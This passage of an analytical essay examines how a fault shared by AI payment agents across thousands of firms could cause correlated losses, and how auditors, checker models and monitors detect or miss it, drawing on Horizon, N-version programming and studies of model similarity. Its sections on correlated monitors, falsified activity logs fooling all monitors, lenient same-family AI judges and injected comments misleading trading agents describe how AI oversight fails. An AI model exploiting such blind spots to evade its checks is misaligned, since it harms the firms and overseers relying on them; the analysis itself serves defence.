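Still, $5 billion is a ceiling on the errors that auditors may pass over, which makes it a poor forecast of what these firms would lose. Auditors plan their work around a lower figure, usually 50% to 75% of materiality, to leave room for errors they miss. The "clearly trivial" threshold is also stricter than it looks, because under FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), errors qualify only if they are inconsequential "whether taken individually or in aggregate". If one firm has 20 errors of $25,000, they total $500,000, and its auditor can't ignore them. The standard has no such test for the same errors spread across 20 firms.

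Managers use much lower thresholds than auditors do. The furniture maker's department head can't approve an invoice above $5,000, and its bookkeeper investigates any difference between the ledger and the bank statement, not just differences above $1 million. This is partly a legal duty for companies with securities registered in the United States, which must keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail". The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the staff's views and isn't a binding rule, explains that this means the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, not what is material. If an error costs little to correct, leaving it alone is unlikely to be reasonable. But the SEC staff also accept that insignificant errors from "systems or recurring processes" generally don't make a company's records inaccurate. A small mistake that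 a payment agent repeats every month might well fall under this exception, because the agent is a system running a recurring process.

Tolerated errors also differ from lost money because a firm can lose money without misstating its profit. If the furniture maker pays a bogus $4,800 invoice and books it as hardware, its profit is $4,800 lower, and the accounts are wrong only about the reason. A firm could lose more than its materiality figure this way and still report its profit correctly.

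The $5 billion total is 5% of the 10,000 firms' combined profit of $100 billion, the same share as at each firm. An investor who owned all of the firms would have no more reason to worry than an investor who owned one. The total matters more to someone who could receive all of it, or to a model provider that could prevent all of it with one fix.

### The average loss stays the same

Correlation doesn't make the expected total any larger, just as it doesn't change the average number of affected firms. If each of the 10,000 firms has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000, the expected total is

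10,000 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $5 million a year.

The average annual loss across the 10,000 firms is the same whether about 100 of them lose the money in a typical year or all of them lose it together about once a century.

Moving from clerks to a shared model could change the 1%. If the agents make fewer mistakes than the clerks did, the expected total loss falls even though the worst year gets worse. Correlation is not evidence that shared models raise the *average* loss. That claim requires evidence that the agents make more frequent or more expensive mistakes than whatever they replaced.

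### Direction

What a common cause can change is the direction of the errors. Suppose now that all 10,000 firms get a payment wrong by $50,000, and that each error is equally likely to be an overpayment or an underpayment. The errors mostly cancel. Their net total averages zero, and its standard deviation is

$50,000 × √10,000 = $5 million.

If one fault pushes every error toward overpayment, nothing cancels and the net total is

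$50,000 × 10,000 = $500 million,

a hundred times as much. Much weaker links also have an effect. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the directions of any two firms' errors, the standard deviation is about $50 million.

The hundredfold difference is in the *net* amount that leaves the group of firms. Gross losses, the total overpaid by the firms that overpay, only double. When the errors go in random directions, about 5,000 firms overpay by a total of $250 million, and other firms' underpayments do nothing to offset their losses. When the errors share a common direction, all 10,000 firms overpay, by a total of $500 million.

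Real payment errors aren't evenly split between overpayments and underpayments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, collects federal agencies' estimates of payments that they shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports a total of about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, of which about $153 billion, or 82%, was overpayments. The rest included underpayments, payments the agencies couldn't classify and "technical" errors, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*. These figures cover benefits and other federal payments, but overpayments seem likely to dominate in business too, since suppliers complain when a customer pays too little and have less reason to when it pays too much.

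A lean like that adds up without any correlation. If 82% of the 10,000 errors were overpayments and the other 18% underpayments, the net total would be

(8,200 − 1,800) × $50,000 = $320 million,

even if every clerk erred independently of every other. So the jump from $5 million to $500 million exaggerates what a shared model would add. Compared with errors that already lean toward overpayment, a fault that pushed them all the same way would raise the net total by a little over half.

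GAO's figures also include a case without AI in which one policy change, something close to a common cause, raised the error rate across a large program. The Department of Health and Human Services attributed an increase in Medicaid's improper payments to more errors in rechecking patients' eligibility and screening providers while it phased out pandemic-era flexibilities.

### Destination

Separate errors also tend to benefit different recipients. If 10,000 firms each overpay a different supplier by $50,000, no supplier gains enough to change its position much, and many will return the money to keep the customer. If the same $500 million goes to one recipient, that recipient can buy a great deal with it and has a reason to make sure the errors continue.

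This is the strongest reason to add up losses that each firm can tolerate. The amounts can also be far below materiality. One bogus invoice of $4,800 a month, just under the furniture maker's approval limit, comes to $57,600 a year at each firm and $576 million across 10,000 firms. The unneeded AI services at $60 a month come to $7.2 million a year across the same number of firms, less than 3% of the "clearly trivial" total, but all of it would go to one company.

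### What firms already lose

Firms already lose money to fraud and error without AI, so a new loss has to be judged against those losses. In the best-known estimate, members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) put fraud losses at 5% of organizations' revenue each year (ACFE, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 2026). Assuming each of the 10,000 firms has revenue of $100 million, that would be $5 million per firm and $50 billion in all, ten times the materiality total.

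The 5% figure is much less certain than it appears. It is the opinion of fraud examiners, and ACFE's description of its methods doesn't explain how they arrived at it. Claims Journal's *Occupational Fraud Costing U.S. Organizations 7% of Revenues, Examiners Report* (2008) put the equivalent figure at 7%. Fraud may have declined since then, or examiners may have changed their minds. ACFE also applies the 5% to gross world product to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion, but gross world product isn't the world's total revenue, because it leaves out firms' sales to each other of goods and services used in production.

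ACFE's case data are more useful. Examiners described 2,402 completed investigations, with a median loss of $104,000 and an average of $1.46 million. A firm would lose $5 million a year from about 48 frauds of the median size, or three or four of the average size. Each examiner reported only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The sample therefore leaves out most small frauds and all undetected ones, and it can't show how often fraud happens.

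It does show that ordinary fraud already fits within auditors' tolerances. In billing schemes, which include invoices from shell companies, the median loss was $90,000, and three-quarters of the losses were $371,000 or less. A hypothetical firm with a materiality threshold of $500,000 could suffer most of these losses without a material misstatement. A typical billing scheme took about $6,400 a month, more than a hundred times the $60 in the AI services example.

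For honest mistakes, the best benchmark comes from APQC, an organization that compares companies' performance. APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate* reports a median rate of duplicate or erroneous payments of 1.5% among 1,686 companies. Even the top performers report 0.8%, according to *Metric of the Month*, an article on APQC's survey. Another article, *Finding and correcting erroneous payments*, reports that the median company gets only 95% of payments right the first time, but that measure counts late payments as errors.

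If the furniture maker makes 10,000 payments a year and matches the median error rate of 1.5%, about 150 of them are duplicate or wrong. A fault in a shared model that caused errors in one payment in a thousand would add ten. APQC's rate counts payments, not dollars, so it can't be converted into a dollar loss, and firms recover some of the money. *Paying vendors twice is a problem*, from the Washington State Auditor's Office, describes specialists who look for duplicate payments and charge only if they find some.

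Companies that sell error-detecting software publish larger and more precise numbers, which deserve more suspicion. Trustmi (2026) claims that $1 in every $48 of its customers' payments involved an error that it prevented, or $5 billion out of $240 billion in a year. That money wasn't lost, and the only estimate of what would have happened without the product is Trustmi's own. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that BILL, a payments company with nearly 500,000 business customers, flagged about $1.5 billion in mistaken or unusual payments in fiscal 2026. That is about $3,000 per customer. Yet BILL also claims that a new feature found an average of $138,000 per customer between August and September. The two figures presumably cover different customers or use different definitions of "unusual", and a flagged payment isn't necessarily wrong.

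Trustmi's review of one global company is more informative. It found that, in one year, both copies of 59 probable duplicates had cleared a payment run. They averaged less than $10,000 each, and about eight in ten had gone through the standard match with a purchase order. Trustmi didn't establish whether the company recovered the money.

### Keeping the money

The multiplication that gives the $500 million diversion leaves out the practical problem of collecting the money. An AI agent can't own anything, so it needs a person or company to receive the money, an account in that recipient's name, and a bank that will accept the payments and allow withdrawals. Each firm also has to accept the recipient as a supplier, and at a well-run firm the purchasing agent can't add suppliers.

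These difficulties grow with the number of firms. A bank's monitoring should flag a new company that suddenly receives $50,000 from each of 10,000 strangers, and if the bank freezes the account, it holds the takings from every firm. Spreading the money over thousands of recipients would avoid the conspicuous account but require thousands of identities and, most likely, many human accomplices. Copies of a model that act alike without communicating would also have to choose the same recipients, which seems much less likely than their sharing a habit of overpaying.

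ACFE's data suggest that thieves often keep what they take. Of the victim organizations, 56% recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it. Banks and other financial institutions also rarely report the fraud. They provided 3% of the tips, and tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, so their tips account for little more than 1% of cases. But all of these frauds had a human insider who could open an account and spend the money. The sample also consists of frauds that worked for a while, so it would rarely include an attempt that a bank blocked on the first day. A thief who tricked other firms' agents from outside would have the same advantages as a human insider in opening accounts, but would still need to move money from 10,000 victims before the first few complained.

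The main exception is a recipient that firms already pay. The provider in the AI services example has a real account, customers and invoices, so banks would have no reason to object to the payments. The same would be true of a large supplier if the agents tended to interpret its invoices too much in its favor. Unlike a shell company, such a company can't disappear, and it can keep the money only as long as its customers don't ask for it back.

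### Losses that nobody collects

A firm can lose money without anyone gaining it, so the obstacles to collecting diverted money are less reassuring than they seem. If a shared fault makes 10,000 purchasing agents order twice as many hinges as their firms need, the hinge makers are paid for real work and nobody has stolen anything, but the firms are left with hinges they don't need. Part of the extra spending is a transfer to the hinge makers, and the rest is steel and labor wasted on the surplus.

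Firms can be harmed even if the thief never collects the money. Suppose the bank freezes the $500 million and later returns all of it. Until then, each firm is short $50,000, which a firm with $10 million in profit can easily cover but a small shop may not be able to. Each firm also has to work out what happened. If that takes ten hours at an assumed cost of $50 an hour, the 10,000 firms together spend $5 million on investigation.

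## Whether correlation makes deviations easier or harder to detect

Most of that $5 million of investigation would be unnecessary if one firm found the fault and told the rest. Defenders of existing controls can therefore argue that a shared fault is easier to find, because thousands of people could notice it and only one needs to. Critics can reply that the people and software looking for errors may also be similar to each other, and so may miss the same ones.

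### Ten thousand small samples

Suppose a shared fault makes 0.1% of payments go wrong at each of 10,000 firms. An auditor who tests 59 random payments at one of these firms has a chance of

1 − 0.999^59 = 5.7%

of drawing at least one bad payment. About 570 of the 10,000 auditors will therefore draw one, and there is no realistic chance that none of them will. Even 51 firms would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one finding. The fault can also be much rarer. If each firm makes 10,000 payments a year and only one is bad, about 59 auditors will still have it in their samples.

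These numbers would be the same if the bad payments had 10,000 unrelated causes. Correlation does change how many firms each finding can help. If the cause is a fault in a shared model, any one of the 570 findings could lead the provider to a correction that protects all 10,000 firms, whereas a finding with an unrelated cause helps only one.

The calculation so far assumes that auditors recognize every bad payment they sample. Suppose they recognize only 1% of them. Their samples contain about 590 bad payments, so if auditors recognize or miss each one independently, there is still a 99.7% chance that they catch at least one. But suppose instead that every bogus invoice has a matching purchase order and delivery record, and there is only a 1% chance that the methods auditors use can expose any of them. Then the chance of discovery is at most 1%, however many samples they take, because all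 the auditors are fooled by the same disguise.

Discovery may also come late. In the earlier example, where each firm pays one bogus $4,800 invoice a month, about 680 auditors would draw at least one of the invoices in a year-end test, but by then the 10,000 firms would have paid out $576 million.

### What one auditor does with one failure

An auditor who finds one failure in 59 payments has an observed rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could be higher. To find her upper limit at 95% confidence, she asks what failure rate, *p*, would produce one failure or none only 5% of the time:

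(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05.

The answer is about 7.8%. If her tolerable rate is 10%, she can rely on the control as planned. If it is 5%, she has to rely on the control less or do more work. One failure in 93 payments would bring the limit down to 5%, so she might test another 34. (She should plan for this in advance. Giving the control a second chance raises the risk of accepting one that fails 5% of the time from just under 5% to about 7.5%.)

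Since the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 97% chance that all 34 extra payments are fine. If they are, she can reasonably conclude that this firm's control works well enough. The PCAOB also requires her to ask what caused the failure, and she may learn that the agent misread a credit note. The firm recovers the money and perhaps adds a rule to block the error. But her opinion covers one company, and she generally can't disclose a client's affairs without its permission.

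For the finding to help anyone else, she or the firm must suspect the model and report the finding to someone who can connect it with other reports. If one in ten of the 570 findings led somebody to suspect the model, and one in ten of those people told the provider, the provider would get about six reports.

Six reports could easily go unnoticed among complaints about ordinary mistakes. If firms also make errors in 1.5% of payments, the median rate in APQC's survey, the 10,000 samples will contain about 8,850 ordinary errors alongside the 590 from the shared fault. The shared fault would be much easier to find if someone could sort all of these errors by cause. Even if the ordinary errors had only 100 causes, each would account for an average of about 89 errors, compared with 590 for the shared fault. Correlation therefore makes a fault easier to detect in pooled records, but not in the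 records of one firm.

Pooling wouldn't have to cover the whole economy. An audit firm with 20 of these clients has about a 32% chance of finding the fault at two or more of them. If 500 such audit firms divided the 10,000 clients among them, about 160 would have the evidence in their own files, though the teams auditing different clients would have to compare findings to notice it.

### When every firm's costs rise together

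Auditors and managers also look for errors by comparing a firm with its peers. This works less well when the peers have the same fault. Suppose the furniture maker's agent overpays for hardware by 3%. If a share *s* of its peers overpay by 3% too, the average for its peers also rises, and the gap that the auditor sees is only

(1 − s) × 3%.

The gap is the full 3% if no peers have the fault, but only 0.75% if three-quarters of them do. An auditor who investigates gaps above 2% will miss the fault once more than a third of the peers share it. A firm without the fault may even attract suspicion. If three-quarters of its peers are overpaying, its hardware costs will be below their average by 2.25% of the normal level, and its auditor may ask whether it left out some invoices.

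Comparing the furniture maker's spending with its own figures from last year works better, and shows a 3% rise. But a manager might attribute the rise to more expensive hardware, and other firms' figures will seem to confirm this because their spending rose too. The comparison also stops working the following year, when the inflated spending becomes the new baseline. Software that learns which payments are unusual from its customers' past payments has the same weakness if those customers share the fault.

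Comparisons with something the agents can't influence still work. The furniture maker can count how many hinges go into a cabinet, or look up the supplier's list price. It could also compare its costs with those of firms that still use clerks, if there are enough such firms.

### A checker that makes the same mistakes

A firm may want a second AI agent to check the first one's work. Suppose the first agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments, and the checker normally misses 5% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the first agent's errors, it catches 95 of them. If it shares the first agent's blind spot for half of the errors, it misses those 50 and 5% of the others, so it catches only about 47. The payment agent would then look more accurate in the firm's records, because they would show about 47 errors instead of 95.

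Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can look the same as genuine agreement to someone monitoring the agents. It recommends treating unanimous agreement about unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models go easy on answers from models similar to themselves. They needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by both being right. They started from an existing one,

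k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two *different* wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer. A score of zero means that the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

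Nine models judged the work of 39 models on 8,707 questions from a test of difficult problems in 14 fields. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's. Each judge then marked the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

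Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some correlation is expected, since a good judge resembles other good models, which earn higher marks. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama had scored 51%.

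This is good evidence that a model is a lenient judge of mistakes like its own, but it doesn't show how many bad payments a checker would miss. The judges had only their own knowledge, while a payment checker can compare an invoice with the purchase order. The judges were also models from 2024, much weaker than the best ones today. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

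A checker can also fail by going along with the first agent. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and distinguish it from the weaknesses that similar models share. A firm can reduce it by having the checker read the invoice before seeing what the first agent decided.

### The detection floor

In chapter 4 of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee work out how much shared errors limit a group of monitors. *N* monitors watch one agent and take readings at regular intervals. Each reading has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of *r*. The average of the readings then has an error variance of

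σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If the monitors' errors are independent, *r* is zero and the variance keeps falling as *N* grows, reaching 0.01σ² with a hundred monitors. If *r* is 0.2, a hundred monitors reduce it only to 0.208σ², and adding more can never bring it below 0.2σ², the level five independent monitors would reach. Nagaraj and Lee call this limit a detection floor. One of their examples is a set of monitors that all read the same activity log, so falsifying the log deceives them all.

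The floor slows detection down but doesn't prevent it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the expected delay before the monitors raise the alarm is

Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / D),

where Δ is the time between readings and α is the false-alarm level. *D* is the amount of information in each round of readings. For a single quantity, it equals half the square of the change in the agent's behavior, divided by the variance above. Suppose the monitors take weekly readings with an α of 0.001, and the agent's behavior changes by half of σ. One monitor needs about 56 weeks to detect this. A hundred monitors with a correlation of 0.2 need about 12 weeks, and a hundred independent monitors need about one.

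The monitors may also never detect a deviation if none of them measures what changed. A hundred programs that track the number and size of payments won't detect an agent that keeps both the same but pays a different supplier. A single program that tracked recipients could detect the change.

The same mathematics also supports the optimistic view. Averaging works because the monitors all measure the same change in behavior, which remains when their random errors cancel. If agents at 10,000 firms develop the same fault, the firms' auditors are also measuring something in common, so anyone who can pool their results can detect the fault more easily. But correlated mistakes among the auditors make detection harder, and a model that both makes the payments and helps audit them can cause both kinds of correlation.

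Applying the result to many firms is only an analogy. Nagaraj and Lee's monitors watch one agent and combine all their readings, which auditors of unrelated firms don't do. The model also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that misbehavior shifts the agent's average behavior without making it more variable. An occasional bogus invoice doesn't fit that pattern well. The theorem shows how a shared source of error limits what a group of monitors can detect, but the correlation of 0.2 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the actual correlation between auditors' errors.

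Nagaraj and Lee also point out that good controls can hide evidence of a fault, because a monitor that checks only results won't detect behavior that a limit has kept within bounds. They recommend recording what the agent *attempts* before the limit blocks it. In the earlier example, agents at three firms read a $4,800 invoice as $48,000. Two firms blocked the payment and had no loss to report, although their blocked payments were evidence of the same fault that cost the third firm money.

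### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented case of people mistaking a shared fault for thousands of local ones involves accounting software rather than AI. The UK's Post Office is a state-owned company whose branches are mostly run by sub-postmasters, who are independent contractors. Between about September 1999 and early 2002, it installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in every branch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses or gains that hadn't happened.

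When Horizon showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable for the difference. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, it prosecuted people in England and Wales using Horizon's figures, on the theory that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain the losses. Authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some after 2013. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution, all but 50 to 60 were convicted, and about 236 went to prison.

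Simple arithmetic shows why each case could look convincing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a given sub-postmaster took money in a particular month, and a 0.01% chance that a software fault caused a shortfall at all three branches in a town. If she examines one branch and finds money missing, theft looks 100 times as likely as a fault. If she examines two and both are short, the explanations are equally likely, because the chance of two independent thefts is also 0.01%. If all three are short, a fault is 100 times as likely as three thefts. An investigator who considers each branch separately can therefore reason correctly from these numbers and still accuse three innocent people.

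The sub-postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived, but each could see only her own accounts. The law made their position worse, because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Several organizations, including BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, have called for a review of this presumption (BCS, 2025).

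The sub-postmasters established the pattern mainly by finding each other. In 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and members of Parliament took up their cause. Forensic accountants from Second Sight then investigated Horizon and reported in 2013 that the Post Office knew of two defects, which had affected 76 of its more than 11,000 branches. A mediation scheme followed but collapsed, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* recounts. By 2016 about 555 claimants were ready to sue together, and in the litigation their expert could study Fujitsu's records of known errors. Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments in two judgments in 2019, the second on December 16, about 20 years after the first branches began using Horizon.

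The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by law in 2024. By mid-2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation. Some had gone to prison or become bankrupt, and others had been held liable for perhaps tens or hundreds of pounds.

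Horizon is strong evidence that pooled data is not enough for detection. The Post Office had every branch's accounts and a contract with the supplier, and hundreds of people told it what was wrong. The Inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false figures, while the company insisted that the data was always accurate. The evidence for this is due in later volumes of the Inquiry's report, which were still some months from completion in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Anyone able to connect the cases also needed a reason to do so, whether the main cause turns out to be ignorance or a refusal to admit the problem.

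The analogy with AI agents has limits. One organization owned Horizon's data and could have compared the branches at any time. Nobody has the accounts of 10,000 unrelated firms, so the pattern is harder to find. But firms are in a much stronger position than sub-postmasters were. A model provider can't prosecute the furniture maker for a shortfall, and the furniture maker can change suppliers or sue, though it might still blame its own bookkeeper. Horizon's victims also noticed the shortfalls right away, because the Post Office demanded the money from them. Horizon is therefore strong evidence that people can misjudge the cause of a known loss for years, but it is little evidence about losses so small and plausible that nobody notices them.

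### Who sees the pattern

A shared fault is easiest to detect when it harms someone who deals with many of the affected firms. In the earlier example of agents that misread a large supplier's new date format, each customer sees only its own late payment, but the supplier has records of hundreds in the same month and a strong incentive to examine them and complain.

If agents at many firms overpay the same supplier, the supplier sees the pattern but would lose money by reporting it. This is the worst case for detection, and the extra $60 a month in AI services is an example. Comparing one firm's bill with other firms' bills doesn't help because they overpay too, and a checker on the same model may accept the reason the purchasing agent recorded.

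The speed of detection matters too. If 10,000 firms receive the same fake invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, a bookkeeper who recognizes it on Wednesday is too late to save the others. If every firm held payments to new bank accounts for five days, her warning could still protect most of them. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention because they change what the agent can do. A delay is more valuable when the firms share a fault than when their problems are unrelated, because one discovery can then stop thousands of payments if the bookkeeper has somewhere to send the warning.

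## Whether using different models breaks the correlation

If firms share faults because they share a model, one remedy is to use different models. A firm can have two models read each invoice and hold the payment if their readings differ. Firms can also use different models from one another, so that a fault in any one model affects fewer firms. Both remedies work best if different models make unrelated mistakes.

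### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had the same hope for ordinary programs. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, programmers independently write N versions of one program and run them together. A voter picks the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

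*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, says each version then went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had set.

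Hard inputs alone can cause such joint failures, in AI models as well as in ordinary programs. Suppose 1% of invoices are confusing, and two unrelated models each misread one in ten of those and none of the rest. Each model then misreads one invoice in 1,000. Both misread one in 100 of the confusing invoices, or one in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all invoices. The correlation between their errors is about 0.1, although neither model influenced the other.

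In this example, the second model still catches at least nine in ten of the first model's errors, so a second model can help a lot even when the two models' errors are not independent. Knight and Leveson's own claim was limited. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they describe independence as one aspect of N-version programming and complain that supporters of the method had misstated what the two researchers did.

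Developers mostly used the method for safety-critical software, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. For the furniture maker, a second model would roughly double the fees for reading invoices. With 10,000 invoices a year and the error rates above, each model would misread ten, including one that both misread, so staff would have 18 disagreements to resolve. Real models would probably disagree much more often, including about harmless things such as how to write a supplier's name.

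### How alike different models are

Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models. According to the summary in Ross, So and colleagues' *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the models agreed on roughly 60% of their incorrect answers, and shared architectures (basic designs) helped to explain this. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time.

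The 60% figure helps estimate what a second model would miss. If two models both misread an invoice but arrive at different amounts, the firm holds the payment. At 60% agreement, that would happen in four out of ten joint errors. But the figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it can't be converted into a value of ρ.

Ross and colleagues also ran their own test on seven models from several companies. Each model decided how much of a stock to buy or sell in 64 scenarios, which varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between the stock's price and an estimate of its true value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, since trading on the gap pushes the price toward the true value. They called the rest of each model's behavior "non-corrective" and measured how closely it matched between the models in each of the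 21 possible pairs.

Non-corrective behavior was more correlated in pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a public ranking based on users' preferences. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

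That conclusion seems too strong. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in this test came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs had both models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a sizable effect. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. Weaker models may also give noisier answers, which would lower their measured correlation even if they had the same underlying tendencies as the stronger ones.

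More importantly, the test compared different models from one provider with different models from several. A firm worried about a shared fault needs to know instead what happens when firms that all use *one* model move to several, and the paper's numbers on this are fairly encouraging. The variance of a single model's non-corrective behavior was 0.021. Averaging over more models brought it down toward 0.010 but no lower. Diversification therefore removed about half of the variance, although Ross and colleagues emphasize the half that remains.

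### From trading to payments

Ross and colleagues then put AI agents in a simulated market for a single share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were AI agents. All the agents in each run used the same model, but their similarity did no harm because the information they shared was good.

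In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that its estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When only AI agents traded, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders did. The comments were a little like an invoice with a hidden instruction sent to 10,000 firms. No run mixed models, so the experiment didn't test diversity directly. But the comments misled all three models the researchers tried, two from Anthropic and one from Google, so a mixture of them would probably have done badly too.

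These results may not carry over to payments, and Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether they apply outside financial markets. Traders affect each other through the price, but payment agents at separate firms have no such link. Non-corrective trading can also be a reasonable response to a trend or to a trader's limited cash, whereas paying a credit note is a mistake.

Payments usually have right answers, so better models should make fewer mistakes, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike. Suppose a better model cuts each firm's chance of a deviation from 1% a year to 0.1% but raises the correlation between firms, ρ, from 0.1 to 0.3. Among 10,000 firms, the average number affected each year falls from 100 to 10, and the standard deviation falls from about 315 to 173. A typical bad year is therefore milder even though the firms are more alike. Ross and colleagues allow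 for this in their theory, where the harm that diversification can't remove depends on both the correlation and the size of the errors.

### What a second provider protects against

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes between two risks. Concentration means that firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even if they have no provider in common. (Elsewhere in this discussion, correlation covers both.) Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the second risk may appear only as a pattern in claims, complaints or lawsuits at many organizations, without a single breakdown that reveals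 it.

This distinction is helpful, but the study measured neither risk. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the study rests on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that Zurich commissioned the study, and summarizes its finding as diversification giving a false sense of security. Insurance executives are well placed to notice how claims might cluster, but 50 interviews can't show how often different models fail together. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) is more careful, noting that using several suppliers can protect against some failures at one of them.

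Suppose each provider has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that causes a bad payment at all its customers. If all 10,000 firms use one provider, such an update hits all of them about once a century. If they divide evenly among ten providers whose faults are independent, the chance of at least one bad update in any year rises to 9.6%, but each update hits only 1,000 firms. The average stays at 100 firms a year, while the standard deviation falls from 995 to 315. Diversity makes incidents more frequent but much smaller, which is better if banks and fraud investigators can cope with 1,000 cases but not 10,000.

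Some faults will affect every provider's model. If one in five faults does, there is still a 0.2% chance each year that all 10,000 firms make the same bad payment, however many providers they use.

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) found the same contrast by simulating AI agents that manage people's investments. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. When only the largest provider's agents received it, share prices fell by at most 1.05% if that provider served about 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. When every provider's agents received it, prices fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares.

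To get this protection, a firm has to know which models its products use. Two payables platforms may rent the same model, and buying from both would then protect the furniture maker against a fault in one platform's software but not against a fault in the model. Zurich recommends that firms map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can switch to an alternative. Using two models from one provider can protect against a flaw in either model, but an outage at the provider may make both unavailable.

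Diversity across firms also raises the average risk if it means some firms use a worse model. Suppose the best model gives a firm a 1% chance of a deviation each year and the next best a 1.5% chance. If half of the 10,000 firms move to the weaker model, the average number affected each year rises from 100 to 125. With a correlation of 0.1 among firms on the same model and none between the two groups, the standard deviation falls from 315 to about 249. Only the firms that moved take on extra risk, but everyone benefits from milder bad years. Ross and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that solving it may take coordination.

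### Varying the rules instead of the models

Kohli also tested ways to make a market-wide sell-off less severe. The table shows how much each one changed the fall that agents cause in their worst 1% of five-day periods. The baseline is a simulation in which agents held 5% of the market and about 80% of them used one provider.

| Measure | Change in the severe fall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | None measurable |
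| Random noise in each agent's views, strongest version | +12% | Clients worse off by about 2.3% a year |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | Slower trades, though clients did slightly better |
| Different settings for automatic risk rules | −52% | None measurable |
| A limit on agents' total trading when it surges | −27% to −59% | The limit applied on 10% to 54% of days |
| Spread trades, varied settings and a limit together | −63% | The limit applied on 0.7% of days |

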